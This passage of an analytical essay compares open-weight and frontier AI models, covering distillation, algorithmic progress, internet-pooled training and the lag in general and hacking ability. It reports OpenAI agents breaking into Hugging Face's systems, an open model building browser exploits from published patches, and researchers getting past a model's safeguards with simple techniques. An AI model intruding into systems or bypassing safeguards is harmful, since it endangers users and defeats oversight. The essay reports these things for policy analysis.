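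The comparison still counts against the view that a tenfold shortage of compute rules out a near-equivalent. But Kimi K2.5 nearly matched the previous summer's leading model, and by the time it appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

In April 2026, Epoch AI analyzed three ways for a developer with less compute to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

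Inventing better methods probably doesn't remove the need for frontier compute. A shortage of compute pushes companies such as DeepSeek toward efficient designs, but it also limits how many ideas they can test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The leading companies also pay researchers more, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice those at DeepSeek.

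Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But whoever copies an advance still has to do a new training run, which might take three months. The leaders can also copy in return, which is especially easy when a rival has published its weights and methods.

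Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, with these results:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

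AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but little on GPQA, where guessing among the four options scores 25 percent. The MATH results alone would suggest that distillation saves a factor of hundreds, but the GPQA results suggest a saving of several times. The broader evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of its training.

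Labs seem able to collect enough outputs for distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold and probably does not close it, even when combined with the other two routes.

### Distillation needs a stronger model

Defenders of the objection can answer that distillation depends on access to a stronger model. It can bring a follower close to the leader but cannot by itself put the follower in front. It also cannot begin until the leader lets outsiders use the model, so followers cannot distill any frontier models that remain unreleased. Epoch AI points out that leaders could also reserve their strongest models for selected customers. The speed at which others catch up therefore depends partly on what the leaders offer, which is close to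 what the objection claimed.

When companies withhold weights but sell access, any customer could distill the model. To slow distillation, they have to restrict who can use the model or what it returns, which reduces their revenue. Anyone can already distill from Kimi K3 without Anthropic's permission, so the leading companies control access only to the capabilities that the best open models still lack.

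Followers also cannot get everything from a teacher. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. A follower has to build its own practice tasks and pay for the compute to train on them.

### Whether better methods favor the largest developers

If new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, the access effect is weaker than a single yearly rate implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. An earlier study had estimated the total gain from 2012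 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times more compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times more to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Nearly all of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and its quantity of training data, both of which help more at large scale. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new methods than small developers have.

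The finding matters more for a hobbyist than for Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used over 400 times more compute than the 2023 training run in that calculation, so it should get most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale. The evidence also comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho describes the extrapolation as heroic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers who expected to stay short of compute might find different methods.

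Better data may even favor smaller developers. In Patel and Han's experiments, better public datasets cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models, which have the capacity to absorb poor data along with the good, but they too worked only with small models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, but they also found that the compute major developers needed to reach one modest fixed score fell 50-fold. This pattern is close to what Pilz and colleagues predicted. The 80 to 90 percent figure may be too high for today's frontier. The top model in the data was GPT-4.5, which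 used an unusually large amount of compute for its performance, and the data end just as reasoning models were spreading. Ho notes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, which makes the elevenfold difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 less surprising.

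### Training over the internet

Howard suggested that volunteers could pool their computers over the internet, and this has turned out to be technically possible. Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. But according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, even the largest models trained this way used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. If the pools did not grow, matching today's frontier would take 6.3 years if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and three years if they cut it to a tenth.

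The pools may well grow, but the leaders can use the same techniques. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed Decoupled DiLoCo, a system that trains one model across distant sites over connections with ordinary internet speeds. A company with many data centers can use it to train on idle chips.

Over a longer period, a group of volunteers might not be necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly 1/20,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. Better methods alone would close that gap in about nine years if they cut the compute needed threefold each year, or in a little over four years if they cut it tenfold. It would take longer if Gundlach and colleagues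 are right that small training runs gain less from new methods.

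## The reply that the delay is too short to matter

Someone can accept that open-weight models trail the frontier and still doubt that keeping a model private achieves anything, because open-weight models catch up within a few months. Diffusion lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests and count from different dates.

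### How researchers measure the lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag between open and closed models by comparing the best scores of each over time on its Capabilities Index. It measured how long the best open model took to match each score reached by the best closed model, and averaged that lag over the period since January 2023. It treated two models as level when the difference between their scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 (125) counted as catching up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months.

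In May 2026 Epoch AI changed its method for measuring the delay. For every day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher adds two months to the average delay.

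*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. Another method is to set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and time how long open models take to cross each one after a closed model has. The threshold results below cover 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

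| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Day of release, November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | Day of release, December 1, 2026 | 175 days |
| Thresholds, public tests | Time from first closed to first open model | 4 to 6 months |
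| Thresholds, private tests | Time from first closed to first open model | 8 to 10 months |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its shortest. If a new open leader came out every four months and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would average about four months.

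Ergo, the best American open model, had a lag nearly three times as long as Kimi's. If Beijing used its proposed export controls to stop Chinese releases, the lag would probably be closer to six months than two.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's two averages come from different methods, and the later one falls well within the earlier one's interval. The threshold data suggest that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has lengthened since. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought the lag was holding steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. The lag has also disappeared before. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

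### What the scores leave out

Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge that these estimates may understate the lag because they leave out unreleased models. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The lag on private tests is almost twice as long as on public ones, most likely because developers tune their models to well-known tests. Lambert says that public benchmarks are easier to overfit and that an average can hide one very bad result. But private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from leaking, and a faulty setup can lower the scores.

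A single index also hides large differences between skills. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. The British and American governments tested its hacking ability that same month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete attack from a known vulnerability. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The general lag would have been a poor guide to K3 for a policy aimed at cyberattacks.

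### The lag in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require a decade of security experience. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, was released in June and did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

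AISI also runs models in simulated networks, where they have to carry out a whole attack unaided. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the results from individual tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks and no network has active defenders. Together the tests give a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

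In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the Capabilities Index built from hacking tests, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) seem to count back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been available since August. If so, the lag at release was shorter, and the estimate gives little reason to think that open models have fallen further behind since AISI's test.

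Neither estimate is a forecast. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11 of The Last Ones, but Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps two months before GLM-5.2 came out. The best open and closed models differed greatly in ability at that moment, even though the past lag had been seven months.

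Open models soon closed much of that difference. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which arrived within five months of Mythos Preview, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. But the frontier has moved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a harder, better-defended network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No one knows how long open models will take to match that.

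### A few months cannot contain a fixed capability

A novice planning a serious attack needs only a model that is good enough for the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year. Models behind the frontier can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

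Attackers can already use downloaded weights to exploit security flaws before users receive the fixes, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) show in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of compute each. The attacker could steal saved passwords and read files from a user who merely loaded a malicious page.

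Published weights also stay available. If a company's restraint delays such a model by five months, the public still has it for 115 of the 120 months in the next ten years. On this view, the delay changes only when the public gets the model. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for spending on resilience follows from this.

### What defenders can do with the time

Toner accepts nearly all of this but values the delay as time to prepare. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when people foresee a dangerous capability to when it becomes widely available. The buffer gets longer if forecasters foresee the capability sooner, or if developers keep frontier models private and so delay its spread.

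The value of the buffer depends on how long the preparation takes. Say a defense takes *D* months to build, defenders start work *F* months before the first model has the capability, and an open equivalent follows *T* months after that model. The buffer is then *F* + *T*, and the public is exposed for *D* − *F* − *T* months, or not at all if the buffer is longer than *D*. With invented numbers:

| Time needed to build the defense | Exposure with no buffer | With a 5-month lag | With a 5-month lag and 2 years' warning |
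|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | None |
| 3 years | 36 months | 31 months | 7 months |

The five-month lag removes five months of exposure in both rows. It still helps when a defense is slow to build, but it is then a small part of the solution, and early warning matters much more. This assumes that somebody starts building the defense and keeps at it. If nobody does, the defense is never ready, and the critics are right that the lag only postpones the exposure.

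Toner suggests several ways to use the time in cybersecurity and biology, while stressing that she is not an expert in either field. For cybersecurity, they include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their practices, building the abilities of frontier models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

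Some preparation remains useful even after the buffer runs out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into measures that make a harmful use harder or costlier to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on infrastructure, the last group includes spare capacity and rapid repair plans, neither of which depends on keeping any model private. The paper adds that good adaptation would make open release safer, so people who want more open models also have reason to support it.

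Toner sets limits on her argument. She acknowledges that AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or that the buffer could be too short if the necessary changes turn out to be very hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and withholding new models would not help with that. She also confines the argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to those.

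### Software and biology

Anthropic deliberately used the buffer in hacking capability by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The company has an interest in presenting its caution as a success, and finding a flaw is only the first step toward fixing it. Still, this is the most concrete evidence that defenders can get something done in less than half a year.

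The Firefox experiment exposes a weakness in this approach, which is that attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw is. A program that finds thousands of flaws will lead to many published fixes, so defenders need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers. Software companies could plausibly change their release practices within months, but many of their customers are slower. Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

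Biology is a harder case than cybersecurity. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei says a defense against a weaponized virus would take years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A lag of four or even ten months is short by comparison. Some of Toner's measures, such as screening DNA orders, should take less time than a new vaccine, but the larger ones have to begin long before any company trains the dangerous model. There is also less evidence about how long the lag would be in biology, since AISI says nobody should infer the lag in other fields from its cyber results.

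### How far restraint produces the lag

The lag depends on how quickly followers catch up, as the case for the reply assumes, but also on whether the leaders release their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, the lag at that level would have been zero. The same holds for every closed model in these comparisons. A short lag therefore shows that withholding the weights caused a short delay rather than none.

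The 64-day delay depended on several companies keeping their weights closed, not on Anthropic alone. Mantell and Stewart report that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was above both. If either Google or OpenAI had published its model's weights then, the public would have had an equivalent to Fable 5.1 before Kimi was released.

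Followers also add a little to the delay. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The extra time did not produce strong protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

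It is harder to say what would have happened over a longer period if the leaders had published everything. Followers could have built directly on the best weights and might have made faster progress. The leaders might have earned less from selling access and had less to spend on the next model, which would have slowed progress at the frontier. So the argument from restraint is secure for any particular model at its launch but speculative beyond that.

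Its practical weight also falls as followers get closer. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities have fallen by two to three months, which leaves that much less time to prepare. The evidence does not show that the lag in general capabilities is heading toward zero. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, eight points above Fable 5.1. But a company deciding whether to withhold a model has to consider how close its own followers are, which an average lag does not show.

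Waiting also hurts defenders who aren't admitted to a private program such as Glasswing. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu argued advanced security tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not only the customers of a few closed companies. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called that claim overstated. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

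Researchers also lose something from the delay. AISI's own transparency team does safety research that requires access to weights, and Lambert notes that scientists in both the United States and China built their work on Llama when it was the best open model. But if a delay of a few months is too short to matter to attackers, it is also too short to set most researchers back much. The exception is research on the newest models, where a study that starts six months late may be too late to influence how companies use them.
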